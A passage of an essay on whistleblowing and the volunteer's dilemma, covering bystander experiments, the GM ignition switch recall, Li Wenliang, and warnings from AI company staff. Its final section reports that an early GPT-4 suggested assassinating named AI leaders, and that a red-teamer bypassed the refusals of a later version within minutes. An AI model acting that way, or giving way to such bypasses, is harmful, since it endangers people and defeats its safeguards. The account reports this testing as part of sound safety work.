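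Wilson and colleagues reply that a warning often needn't contain any secrets. The finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the company's training methods are. This answers the commercial worry better than the safety one because, as Bostrom pointed out, just knowing that something is possible can help someone who would misuse it. Wilson and colleagues also know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets, but AI staff have had little legal protection so far, and more might do so if protection were wider.

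Their stronger reply is that the law can treat recipients differently depending on how far the information is likely to spread. They distinguish disclosure inside the company, to a government body, and to the public or press. US trade secret law already makes a similar distinction by letting people disclose secrets in confidence to an attorney or government official, or to a court under seal, but not to a newspaper or competitor. The exemption applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it again doesn't cover dangers that are legal.

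Grading works only if the recipient keeps the information secret, and government files can leak or become public. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety and security before passing the reports on. An employee can also tell a regulator how the dangerous capability works and tell a wider audience only that the company has ignored a warning.

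A good recipient must be willing to act on a report as well as keep it secret. A company's lawyers will keep it secret, but they may have reasons to bury it. If the company and the regulator both do nothing, SB 53 does not protect an American employee who goes to the press, and S.1792 would not either. LawAI considers it a gap that SB 53 withholds this protection even when the danger is imminent. The European Directive protects public disclosure if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, or if the public faces an imminent danger.

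Without some protected last step, the employee is back in the volunteer's dilemma, with no protection if she speaks out. With one, a single optimist can still publish, but except in an emergency, other people will have had a chance to find her mistake first. Most whistleblowers already seem to follow this order. A journalist who has worked with many of them reports in the Transformer article that almost all had tried an official channel before approaching the media. One AI employee in the survey thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel if one existed.

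## Whether larger groups leave the task undone

Better channels matter most if, without them, each person would leave a necessary warning to the others, so that nobody gave it. Diekmann's game predicts that this will happen, and more often in larger groups. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, a person alone always volunteers, but 17% of the time nobody in a group of ten does.

The prediction contains two separate claims. The first is the bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to act when others could act too. The second is that a group is less likely to contain anyone who acts than if one person were alone, which Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, calls the group bystander effect. Waiting is a collective failure only if this second claim holds. For example, if a person would report a gas leak 50% of the time when she alone had noticed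 it, but only 20% of the time when four others had noticed it as well, the chance that at least one of the five reports it is 67%. The leak is then more likely to be reported than if one person had noticed it, even though each person is less likely to report it.

### The intercom experiment

Research on bystanders began after a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York in 1964. *The New York Times* reported that at least 38 people had watched from their apartments without calling the police. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it* that Manning, Levine and Collins concluded in 2007 that there was no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. Even if the report had been accurate, it could not have shown that 38 witnesses were less likely to call the police than one, since nobody knows what a single witness would have done.

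Darley and Latané designed their experiment with the newspaper's version in mind, but the results don't depend on that version. They put each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing, but she could leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the hall. The researchers varied how many other people she believed were listening.

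| People who could help, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time | Chance that at least one person reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column shows the chance that at least one person acts, which is one minus the chance that everybody holds back. For five people who each act 31% of the time, that is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. Students who believed four others were listening were almost two thirds less likely to report than those who believed they were the only listener, but with five such listeners the victim would have been about as likely to get help as with one.

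The victim would have waited longer for help from a larger group, though. Darley and Latané used the same calculation to estimate, second by second, the chance that someone had reported the fit. After 45 seconds, that chance was 50% with a lone bystander and zero with a group of five. After the first minute, the chance of help was high for every group size.

Students who failed to report were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected them, although the results show that it had. Asking people whether they are leaving a problem to their colleagues may therefore reveal very little.

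The group figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 students who believed that four others were listening. Four of the 13 reported the fit in time, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 61%. The chance that at least one person in the group would report it in time would then be between 38% and 99%.

The calculation also depends on people deciding independently. The students in the intercom experiment did, because each was alone. Witnesses to a real emergency often watch each other or face the same confusing scene, so they may all hold back. Suppose that half of all emergencies are so ambiguous that nobody helps, and that in the other half each of five witnesses helps 62% of the time. Each witness still helps 31% of the time overall, but the chance that anyone helps falls from 84% to 50%.

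### Later studies of emergencies

Psychologists have since repeated the comparison in many settings. Fischer and colleagues reviewed this research in 2011 and found the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when in a group, in 70% of the studies. Campos-Mercade used their data to calculate the group's chance of helping in the 80 studies that allowed it. The person in need was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of these studies and from a single bystander in the other 32, which show the group bystander effect.

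Groups tended to do worse than a single bystander only in studies where more than about 80% of lone bystanders helped. A group has little room to improve on someone who is already very likely to help. If a lone bystander helps 85% of the time, a group of five matches that rate only if each member helps at least 32% of the time. If a lone bystander helps 20% of the time, each of the five needs to help only 4.4% of the time.

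Part of this pattern could be an artefact, as Campos-Mercade acknowledges. If the lone bystanders in a study happen to be unusually helpful, the study will show both a high rate of lone helping and an apparent drop in help when people are added, even if group size makes no difference. Rates of lone helping also account for only about a fifth of the variation between studies.

Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied surveillance footage of public conflicts in several countries rather than staged emergencies. Somebody intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and victims were on average more likely to get help when more bystanders were present. These bystanders could see each other, so the finding doesn't rest on the independence assumption. But the researchers did not control crowd size, and a fight on a busy street may attract help for reasons other than numbers, such as the presence of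 the victim's friends.

### Tests with money

Economists have tested Diekmann's game by paying people according to their own and their group's choices. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer at all, whereas the theory predicts that they would be more likely to.

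Their groups had between 2 and 12 members and played the game 20 times. Kopányi-Peuker tried much larger groups, with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia who each made one decision. If anyone volunteered, everybody in the group got €10, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8. The table gives the results, with the equilibrium prediction in brackets.

| Group size | Cost €5: each volunteers | Cost €5: groups with a volunteer | Cost €8: each volunteers | Cost €8: groups with a volunteer |
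|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% (29%) | 67% (65%) | 20% (11%) | 41% (28%) |
| 15 | 20% (5%) | 100% (52%) | 11% (2%) | 100% (21%) |
| 39 | 23% (2%) | 100% (51%) | 23% (0.6%) | 100% (20%) |
| About 100 | 21% (0.7%) | 100% (50%) | 18% (0.2%) | 100% (20%) |

About a fifth of the people in groups of 100 volunteered, a share no lower than in groups of 15, although theory predicts that they should almost never do so. Every one of the larger groups succeeded in getting at least one volunteer. There were only 16 of these groups, but the result is what one would expect from those individual rates. Small groups often failed, especially when volunteering was expensive. Large groups instead had too many volunteers, with about 20 people in a group of 100 paying for something that one of them could have provided.

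Kopányi-Peuker reports that in an experiment by Franzen (1995), in which people had up to 100 partners, volunteering again didn't fall steadily as groups grew. In Hillenbrand and Winter (2018), people who were unsure how many others were in their group, as witnesses often are, also volunteered more than the theory predicts, and the cost of volunteering had no systematic effect. But the group size stayed at three throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether larger groups fail more often.

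Volunteers in these games got a share of the benefit. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) tested a situation closer to an emergency, in which helping benefited only a stranger. In a Copenhagen laboratory, a "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until somebody helped. There were one, two or four bystanders with 24 points each, and the first to help paid 4 points. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait.

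Of the bystanders who were alone, 61% helped at once and 25% never helped. In groups of four, only 11% chose to help at once, but the share who would never help rose only to 35%. Most of the others were willing to help but hoped somebody else would do it first, as in the waiting game described earlier. Victims still got help more often when more bystanders were present, 75% of the time with one, 93% with two and 98% with four. Help also came slightly sooner on average in larger groups, though that difference could be due to chance. When the bystanders played again with a running clock, victims got help 79%, 88% and 92% of the time.

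Groups don't always find a volunteer so quickly. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017), which Kopányi-Peuker also describes, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those, the volunteer came forward only in the last moments. If the danger had been growing in the meantime, volunteering that late would have done much less good.

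### Why larger groups usually find somebody

The bystander effect requires only that people take some account of the others, but for larger groups to fail more often, people must cut back by almost exactly the right amount. In the earlier example, a selfish group of 100 fails 20% of the time because each person volunteers only 1.6% of the time. If each person volunteered 5% of the time instead, a difference that would hardly matter in a pair, the group would fail only 0.6% of the time.

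Random errors in people's choices can produce such an excess. Goeree and colleagues used a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, especially when the two are almost equally good. With only one added parameter, for the amount of randomness, the model could explain why failures became rarer in larger groups. They also found that some people volunteered much more often than others, and fitted a second model that allowed for these differences.

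Campos-Mercade checked several explanations against the Copenhagen results. One was that some people enjoy being the helper and always step in, as Bergstrom and colleagues had found in their experiment. If a quarter of bystanders were like this, 68% of victims with four bystanders would have got help immediately. Only 34% did, and no bystander chose to help immediately every time. Mistakes didn't explain the result either. A lone bystander has no reason to delay, so helping late would be a mistake, and only 14% of lone bystanders' choices were to help late.

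The best explanation was that some people never help. About 30% of the bystanders refused more or less consistently, whatever the size of their group. The chance that everyone in a group is such a person is 30% for one bystander, 9% for two and 0.8% for four. The actual shares of victims who got no help were 25%, 7% and 2%. Altruism explains why anyone paid to help a stranger, but it doesn't explain why larger groups did better. The model predicts that larger groups would have done worse if all the bystanders had been equally altruistic.

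Another experiment, in Hamburg, tested this more directly by varying the share of willing people. Campos-Mercade gave each of 378 participants €10 and the chance to pay €3 so that a stranger with nothing would get €5. Participants decided alone or in groups of two or three, and one payment was enough. After seeing who paid when alone, Campos-Mercade sorted participants into pools of six and told them how many in their pool had paid alone.

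Willing people relied on each other. In groups of three, they paid 40% of the time when their pool was mostly willing and 60% of the time when it was mostly unwilling. When alone, they paid about 85% of the time in both kinds of pool. In a later round, participants said what they would do for each possible number of willing people in the pool. A group of three was 29 percentage points more likely than a single person to help the stranger when one person in six was willing, but 9 points less likely when all six were. The group and the single person were equally likely to help when about five in six were willing, which is close to the turning point in the studies of emergencies.

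The theory gives a similar figure for a group of ten with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2. As long as at least 16% of people are willing to volunteer, they volunteer often enough to make up for those who won't, and the group succeeds 83% of the time. A single person does better only if more than 83% of people would act when alone. Larger groups are therefore a disadvantage mainly for tasks that almost anyone would do when alone.

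*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* offers another reason why the results don't follow the simple theory. A volunteer may need to make an effort to remember the job or do it properly, so her success is a matter of degree. Adding people can either raise or lower the chance that the job gets done, depending on how quickly success increases with effort.

As a group grows, its members may be better off even if it fails more often. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, proved this for people who have different costs of volunteering and know only their own. Nobody's expected welfare falls as the group grows, and people with high costs gain because they can more safely leave the task to someone with a low cost. In a very large group, everyone does as well as a person who is alone and has the lowest possible cost. The result is theoretical and counts only the welfare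 of the group's members. It leaves out, for example, the harm to the public when nobody in the group gives a warning.

### A test among online workers

The largest experiment took place on a German website where people do small paid jobs. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 of its users to judge whether online comments contained hate speech, without telling them it was an experiment. Rating 30 comments took about 15 minutes and paid €0.90. Each worker then learned that her team of 3, 30 or 300 people needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anybody volunteered, everyone on the team would get a further €0.90.

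In teams of 3, 51% of people volunteered, compared with 55% in teams of 30 and 53% in teams of 300. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. At that rate, a team of 300 would have had nearly 160 volunteers when only one was needed. An experiment with another 2,733 workers gave almost the same result.

The workers understood the incentives. When the bonus depended only on a worker's own decision, 68% did the extra task, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. Belonging to a team therefore made people less willing to do the task, but the size of the team made no further difference, even though 93% of them could remember the size afterwards.

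Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that the purpose of the work mattered, since the ratings were for real research on hate speech. In a follow-up with 338 people, they told some that nobody would use the extra ratings. In that group, volunteering fell from 72% in teams of 3 to 55% in teams of 30. Among those who believed the work was useful, it fell from 73% to 64%, a drop that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that people calculate less when a job seems worthwhile, but each of the four conditions had only about 85 people, too few to show that the two drops really differ.

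Workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, whereas a purely selfish worker would do the reverse. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look lazy when they believe others are helping, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes. People may instead assume that others will choose as they do. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found the same link in two-player games. But when the researchers told players what to expect from the other person, players leaned towards the opposite choice, though less strongly than they should have. A company that assures its staff that colleagues always report problems may therefore make some of them less likely to report one.

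### From strangers to employees

No one in these experiments had to risk much. Helping cost about 14 euro cents in Copenhagen and at most €8 in Amsterdam and Valencia, and on the German website it took 15 minutes' work. By contrast, someone who raises an alarm about her employer may lose her income and her career.

Small sums give only a rough idea of how people respond to a much higher cost. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, raising the cost from €5 to €8 clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three, though Healy and Pate (2018) found that higher costs discouraged people in groups of two and six. In both experiments, volunteers still came out ahead if nobody else would have acted. An employee who gives up her career to prevent harm to the public usually won't come out ahead unless she cares a great deal about the public.

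Having more witnesses probably helps people in her position. Campos-Mercade applies the Hamburg findings to whistleblowing and concludes that where few workers would accept retaliation, a group is more likely than a single witness to report wrongdoing. If only 5% of staff would speak up, one witness will almost certainly stay silent, while ten have a 40% chance of including someone who speaks. It is still more likely that all ten stay silent, but this has little to do with waiting for each other, so reducing what they stand to lose would achieve much more than telling them not to wait.

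The 40% figure is again correct only if people decide independently, which is doubtful inside a company. If colleagues answer to the same manager and all saw what happened to the last person who complained, a fear that silences one is likely to silence the others. The real chance that at least one of ten speaks could therefore be well below 40%.

Colleagues also know each other, unlike most participants in these experiments. Krueger and coauthors asked 250 students to imagine deciding whether to volunteer for an electric shock. A volunteer would take one shock, but if neither the student nor her partner volunteered, each would take two. When the partner was the person closest to them, 87% volunteered, compared with 68% when it was a distant acquaintance. The shocks were imaginary, but the result suggests that colleagues might do more for each other than strangers would. It may not apply to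 raising an alarm, because a warning that protects the public can make the volunteer's friends lose their jobs too.

Another difference is that participants in these games knew the act was good, and surplus volunteers only wasted some money. People vary, which makes a large group likely to contain a volunteer. If an act might be harmful, the same variety makes the group likely to contain somebody who acts by mistake. So evidence that large groups seldom leave a job undone, though reassuring about the volunteer's dilemma, is a reason to worry about the unilateralist's curse.

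The economic experiments also told people exactly what would happen if nobody acted. Campos-Mercade did this to rule out pluralistic ignorance as an explanation. Employees who have seen a worrying test result rarely get such a clear statement, and may judge from their colleagues' behaviour whether there is any danger.

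## What the silence of colleagues shows

When many people know of a possible danger and none of them raises an alarm, they may have decided that speaking would do more harm than good. They may also be afraid, unsure what they have seen, or waiting for someone else to speak. By the earlier calculation, their silence is strong evidence against speaking only if they would have felt free to speak.

### The smoke experiment

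To study how people react to an unclear danger, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room. According to *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of people who were alone reported it. In groups of three, somebody reported it only 38% of the time. When participants sat with two of the researchers' assistants, who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

If each person in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, and had decided independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. The observed rate of 38% comes from only eight groups, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even the top of that range is far below 98%.

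Hoping that someone else would get up can't explain so large a drop. If reporting the smoke were a hundredth as bad for each person as leaving a fire unreported, all three would stay in their seats only once in a thousand times in the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma. Most of them presumably doubted that there was a fire. People alone with the same smoke usually reported it, so the most likely source of that doubt is the calm of the other two.

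In the intercom experiment, by contrast, the danger was clear but nobody could see what the others were doing. Darley and Latané suggested that a bystander in that position may worry that a second attempt to help would cause confusion. Groups there still did about as well as one person, but groups in the smoky room, where everyone could see that nobody had gone for help, did much worse.

An office combines the two situations. Staff see each other's calm faces in meetings but don't know whether a colleague has already made a confidential report.

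In the experiment, some participants sat with assistants who had been told to ignore the smoke. Commenters on the essay point out that these assistants may have looked like people who knew what it was. If each member of the groups without assistants had reported the smoke 10% of the time, someone would have reported it in 27% of those groups. The actual figure was somewhat higher, which may mean that puzzled people are less reassuring than assistants acting calm, though with eight groups the difference could easily be chance.

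Colleagues may also read each other better than strangers do. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers. *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention* (Rutkowski et al., 1983) reports evidence that adding people makes help less likely in a loosely connected group but more likely in a close one.

Silence that comes from people watching each other can end quickly. After a car accident, the psychologist Robert Cialdini saw driver after driver pass without stopping. He pointed at one and told him to call the police, then pointed at two others and told them to pull over. They obeyed at once, and drivers coming the other way saw the stopped cars and stopped too. The drivers who had passed earlier had probably not considered whether he needed help.

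### How often employees keep quiet

About half of employees who see misconduct at work don't report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions*. Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics, drew on more than 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies in 58 countries. In an earlier American survey, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69% of witnesses reported what they saw.

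If half of witnesses keep quiet about things they consider wrong, one colleague's silence is at most 2-to-1 evidence that nothing is wrong.

Powerful people keep quiet too. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said that in the past two years they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct, compared with 19% of employees. Board members may simply learn of more misconduct. But four in ten also said they had faced retaliation for reporting misconduct or seen someone else face it, compared with 16% of employees, so seniority doesn't seem to remove the fear of retaliation.

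Fear is a common reason for silence, though not the only one. Among people who would not report misconduct, 59% mentioned fear of retaliation, according to the employment law firm Outten & Golden, citing Ethisphere's 2025 report. More than a fifth of employees who knew their employer had a policy against retaliation doubted the employer would enforce it. The remaining 41% of those who would stay silent gave other reasons, and some may have thought a report would achieve nothing or do harm.

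Surveys probably undercount people who are waiting for a colleague to speak up, because they may not notice that they are waiting, like the intercom students. Organisational psychologists have found a workplace bystander effect: people are less likely to raise an issue with a manager if they think colleagues also know about it.

People who do report misconduct often say they suffer for it. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's worldwide surveys, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, in both the 2020 and 2023 reports, according to Jaclyn Jaeger. In the United States, the rate was 44% in the survey released in 2018, double the 22% of 2013. In another of the organisation's surveys, covering more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, only 8% described a culture in which people speak up, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*.

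These rates measure retaliation as employees perceive it, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics & Compliance in Workplace* (2021). An employee who misses a promotion after making a report may wrongly blame the report, while another may never learn that a manager marked her down for making one. A better measure would compare people who reported a problem with people who saw the same problem and kept quiet. Fear alone also seems unlikely to explain why employees keep quiet, since the American survey found record levels of reporting in the same years that the retaliation rate doubled.

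Academic research mostly concerns smaller risks. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarises the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison's review of 158 papers from 2014 to 2021. She defined speaking up as informal communication with people higher in the organisation and left out whistleblowing to outsiders. An employee who suggests a better procedure to her manager risks much less than one who calls a regulator, so people are probably even quieter about what outsiders would most want to know.

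### General Motors and the ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because a jolt or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch out of its "run" position. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) puts the death toll at more than 100 by the summer of 2015.

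GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. His team interviewed over 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. The table is based on the summary Valukas (2014) gave the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, with some details from Jennings and Trautman.

| When | What people at GM knew | What they did |
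|---|---|---|
| Before the Cobalt's launch | Test drivers had reported engines cutting out. One engineer knew that the switch was below GM's specification | The engineer approved the switch |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers knew that the cars could stall while moving, but not that this disabled the airbags | They took possible repairs to committees, which rejected them as too costly. GM sent dealers a service bulletin |
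| 2006 | The same engineer knew that he had authorised a stronger switch | He kept the old part number, which hid the change |
| 2007–2010 | Staff began to notice that airbags were failing in Cobalt crashes | They did not connect this with the switch, though people outside GM had |
| 2011–2012 | Staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and outside lawyers had warned of heavy damages | The investigation dragged on, and the engineer denied having changed the switch |
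| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and found the change | GM took another ten months to begin the recall |

Some people did raise the alarm inside the company. In 2005 an employee driving a similar car hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour. The engine died, and a car behind had to swerve. The employee told several engineers and managers that it was a serious safety problem and added, "I'm thinking big recall." The same year, an engineer proposed a new key design, and managers rejected it. Anyone could send such a warning, but it had no effect unless somebody with authority acted on it, so one person acting alone was not enough. Even a report to the federal safety regulator might not have been enough, because the regulator learned of a fatal Cobalt crash and did not open an investigation.

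Honest error explains much of the delay in 2004 and 2005. Many people's lack of concern went back to a single judgment by the engineers, who believed that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. They therefore treated the fault as a matter of "customer convenience", which made it seem reasonable to ask whether a repair was worth the money. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports Valukas's conclusion that this classification directly reduced the urgency of the work.

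The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejected this explanation and argued that GM's own management treated stalling as a safety defect. Jennings and Trautman are also wary of it. They observe that lawyers hired by a company to investigate it don't conclude that staff knowingly traded safety for money. Valukas himself could not rule out that cost-cutting played a part. A misunderstanding about airbags doesn't explain the delay from 2011 on, since staff by then knew of the pattern and had a good idea of the cause.

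Waiting for others also played a large part. Witnesses told Valukas about the "GM salute", in which a person crossed his arms and pointed outwards at others to indicate that the responsibility was theirs. They also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nodded in agreement to a plan, then left and did nothing. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes his conclusion that a "proliferation of committees" had let people disown responsibility. With so many, an engineer could sincerely believe that another committee was dealing with the switch.

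Acting also had drawbacks for the employee. An engineer who wanted a change that affected other models became responsible for the extra cost in those models too, at a time when GM was cutting staff and spending. One employee was reluctant to press safety issues because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so, according to a passage of the Valukas report that the World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes. But only "a small number" of those interviewed suggested a fear of retaliation, as CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) notes, and some worried more about delaying a new car. Employees may have been unwilling to admit such fears to lawyers working for the company.

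GM also taught its staff to write calmly. In a 2008 presentation, it told them to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design" and "safety" with "potential safety implications", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. People in the smoke experiment chose their own facial expressions, whereas a GM engineer reading a colleague's report would have found calm wording even if the colleague was privately alarmed.

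The reasons for silence therefore shifted over the decade. At first most of the engineers saw no danger. Later, different people knew about the stalls, the airbags and the altered switch, and each could leave the rest to a committee. As GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told staff in a speech about the findings, nobody took the problem to the top of the company. There is little sign that anyone considered a public warning and decided it would do harm.

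### The warning in Wuhan

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, shared details from a patient's medical records in a group chat on WeChat. The details pointed to infection with a coronavirus like the one that causes SARS, a dangerous lung disease. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours, and he was one of eight people they detained, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Exonerates Late Whistleblowing Doctor Li Wenliang*. He died of Covid-19 on 7 February 2020, aged 34.

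The patient's own doctors presumably knew at least as much as Li, an ophthalmologist, and Hong Kong Free Press's *Wuhan police inappropriately punished whistleblower doctor Li Wenliang* (2020) describes him as one of a group of doctors who posted warnings about the virus that month. Because several people spoke at about the same time, without a long wait for somebody to go first, the volunteer's dilemma is a poor explanation of any silence that followed.

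Fear is a much better explanation for the colleagues' silence. The police reprimanded Li, threatened him with arrest and made him sign a promise to commit no more "law-breaking actions", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. He had written to other doctors, not to the press, so a colleague who heard of his treatment would have learned that even a private warning was dangerous. After 3 January, outsiders could conclude very little about what Wuhan's doctors believed from how few warnings they gave.

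Some doctors may also have stayed silent because they doubted the diagnosis. Li wrote of "seven cases of SARS", according to Taiwan News, but the cause was a new virus related to SARS. A careful doctor might have waited for a firmer diagnosis, since a false report of SARS could have caused panic in a large city. But Li was right that his colleagues might be facing a dangerous infection, which was mainly what they needed to know.

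The official investigation looked at how the police had treated Li. Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor Inappropriate, Investigator Says* (2020) reports that China's top disciplinary body formed the investigating team on the day he died, and that the team concluded in March that a local police station had followed irregular procedures and issued an "inappropriate reprimand". The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. One deputy chief received a demerit, and the officer who had reprimanded Li was admonished. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) observes that the investigators admitted the police had acted improperly but avoided pursuing the question further. By blaming one station, they left open whether more senior officials had wanted the doctors silent, and how many other doctors had kept quiet as a result.

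We should therefore interpret silence differently in the two cases. Most of GM's engineers in 2005 would probably have told a trusted friend that the switch was a nuisance and not a danger, whereas a doctor in Wuhan in January 2020 might have confided that she was very worried.

### When silent colleagues are right

Officials investigated these cases because people had died, and nobody investigates when keeping quiet turns out well. Suppose engineers at a large company look into 1,000 worrying reports and drop them all, and are right to do so in 990 cases. The other ten lead to deaths and investigations. Anyone who knew the company only from those investigations would think its engineers were always wrong to keep quiet, although they were right 99% of the time.

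Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who know which part failed can search 41 million documents and find the e-mail predicting a recall. The managers who received it in 2005 did not know which part would fail, and would also have received complaints about faults that came to nothing. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, asks whether it is fair to blame GM's lawyers for not alerting their seniors, since junior lawyers rarely do so unless they are nearly certain. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the lawyers' silence was weak evidence that the cars were safe.

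The other evidence has a similar bias. Staff surveys count silence about misconduct, however it ended. An employee who became suspicious and then found an innocent explanation has no misconduct to report, so the surveys don't count her sensible silence. Latané and Darley chose a situation in which a person ought to get up and tell someone. All this research can explain how silence misleads people, but it doesn't estimate how often silent colleagues are right.

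People who take their colleagues' silence as a sign that nothing needs doing may well be right most of the time. Several commenters on *Bystander Apathy* defend taking cues from others because it saves everyone from having to investigate everything alone. A man lying on the pavement is often asleep, and if every passer-by woke him to check, he would get no rest. The people who walk past may include a neighbour who knows that he sleeps there. Silent colleagues may likewise know that a second test contradicted an alarming first one, or that a repair is already under way.

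It is hard to judge what colleagues know from their silence alone. In 2005 it would have seemed sensible for the employee who hit the pothole to defer to GM's engineers, who had studied the fault and had an argument for why it was not dangerous. The employee had only had one frightening drive. If the employee had asked for that argument, the engineers would have talked about steering a stalled car to the roadside, and not about whether its airbags still worked.

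## Alarms raised by AI company staff, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Nathan Labenz, an outside tester for OpenAI, asked the company why he shouldn't worry, and its staff said they couldn't tell him. His company, Waymark, was a small OpenAI customer. That August, OpenAI had given him early access to the model that became GPT-4, and he had joined its red team, a group of outsiders who look for dangerous behaviour before a model's release.

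### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 tests

Labenz tested the model unpaid for two months, working about 80 hours a week. He describes what he found in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from November 2023. The first version would help with anything. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some of them. OpenAI later sent a version meant to refuse unsafe requests, but he got around its refusals within minutes.

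He still thought GPT-4 was safe to release because it wasn't powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but the next model worried him more. He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release and how it would control stronger systems. The staff said they had a plan but couldn't tell him anything about it. He said he would have to take his concerns to somebody above them, and they neither encouraged nor forbade it.

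About 30 people were on the red team, so others could have spoken too. By Labenz's account, only half of them were engaged, and most had little skill in using language models. After the release, the Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them, who shared concerns about how fast such models were advancing. One tester, Aviv Ovadya, called for more thorough testing in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. It is unclear how many of the testers also doubted that OpenAI could control its next model, which was Labenz's main worry.

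Labenz asked a few friends in AI safety research what to do. None had heard a credible description of the model's abilities, and what he told them worried them too. In a longer spoken account published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he recalls that nearly all of them told him to approach OpenAI's board and advised him, "Don't blow it up." The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. She promised to look into the safeguards.

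Meanwhile another tester Labenz had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. Labenz thinks this tester feared that news of such powerful AI would speed up the race to build it, and so saw even a private talk with friends as an information hazard. OpenAI dropped Labenz from the programme for talking to outsiders. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

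He considered going to the press or to a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one he had tested, and much better safeguards. He concluded that he had seen only an early stage of the work. If he had gone to the press in October, he would have told the public that OpenAI's safeguards didn't work just before the company showed that it could build better ones. Waiting left him free to tell the story later, whereas he couldn't have taken it back once he had told it.

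His concerns had some basis, however. He had reported that GPT-4 would play a criminal who tricks people into revealing personal information, and the same request kept working on new versions for about a year. He kept the story to himself for that year, partly to protect his relationship with OpenAI, and published it after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. His account relies on his memory, and he names no one else involved. He says OpenAI later told him it had learned from the episode and would do some things differently.

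### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Labenz was an unpaid volunteer, so he lost no income when he was dropped. Daniel Kokotajlo had far more to lose when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the whistleblower support group AIWI, his refusal put at risk about $2 million in equity that he had already earned, or 85% of his family's net worth.

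AIWI, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, says such agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees for life and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. Altman denied reports that departing staff had to sign or risk losing their equity, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits "there's no proven playbook"*. If the figure is roughly right, hundreds of people knew about these terms and had a strong financial reason not to complain. Their silence was no evidence of what they thought about safety at OpenAI, but outsiders could not know that until Kokotajlo refused to sign.

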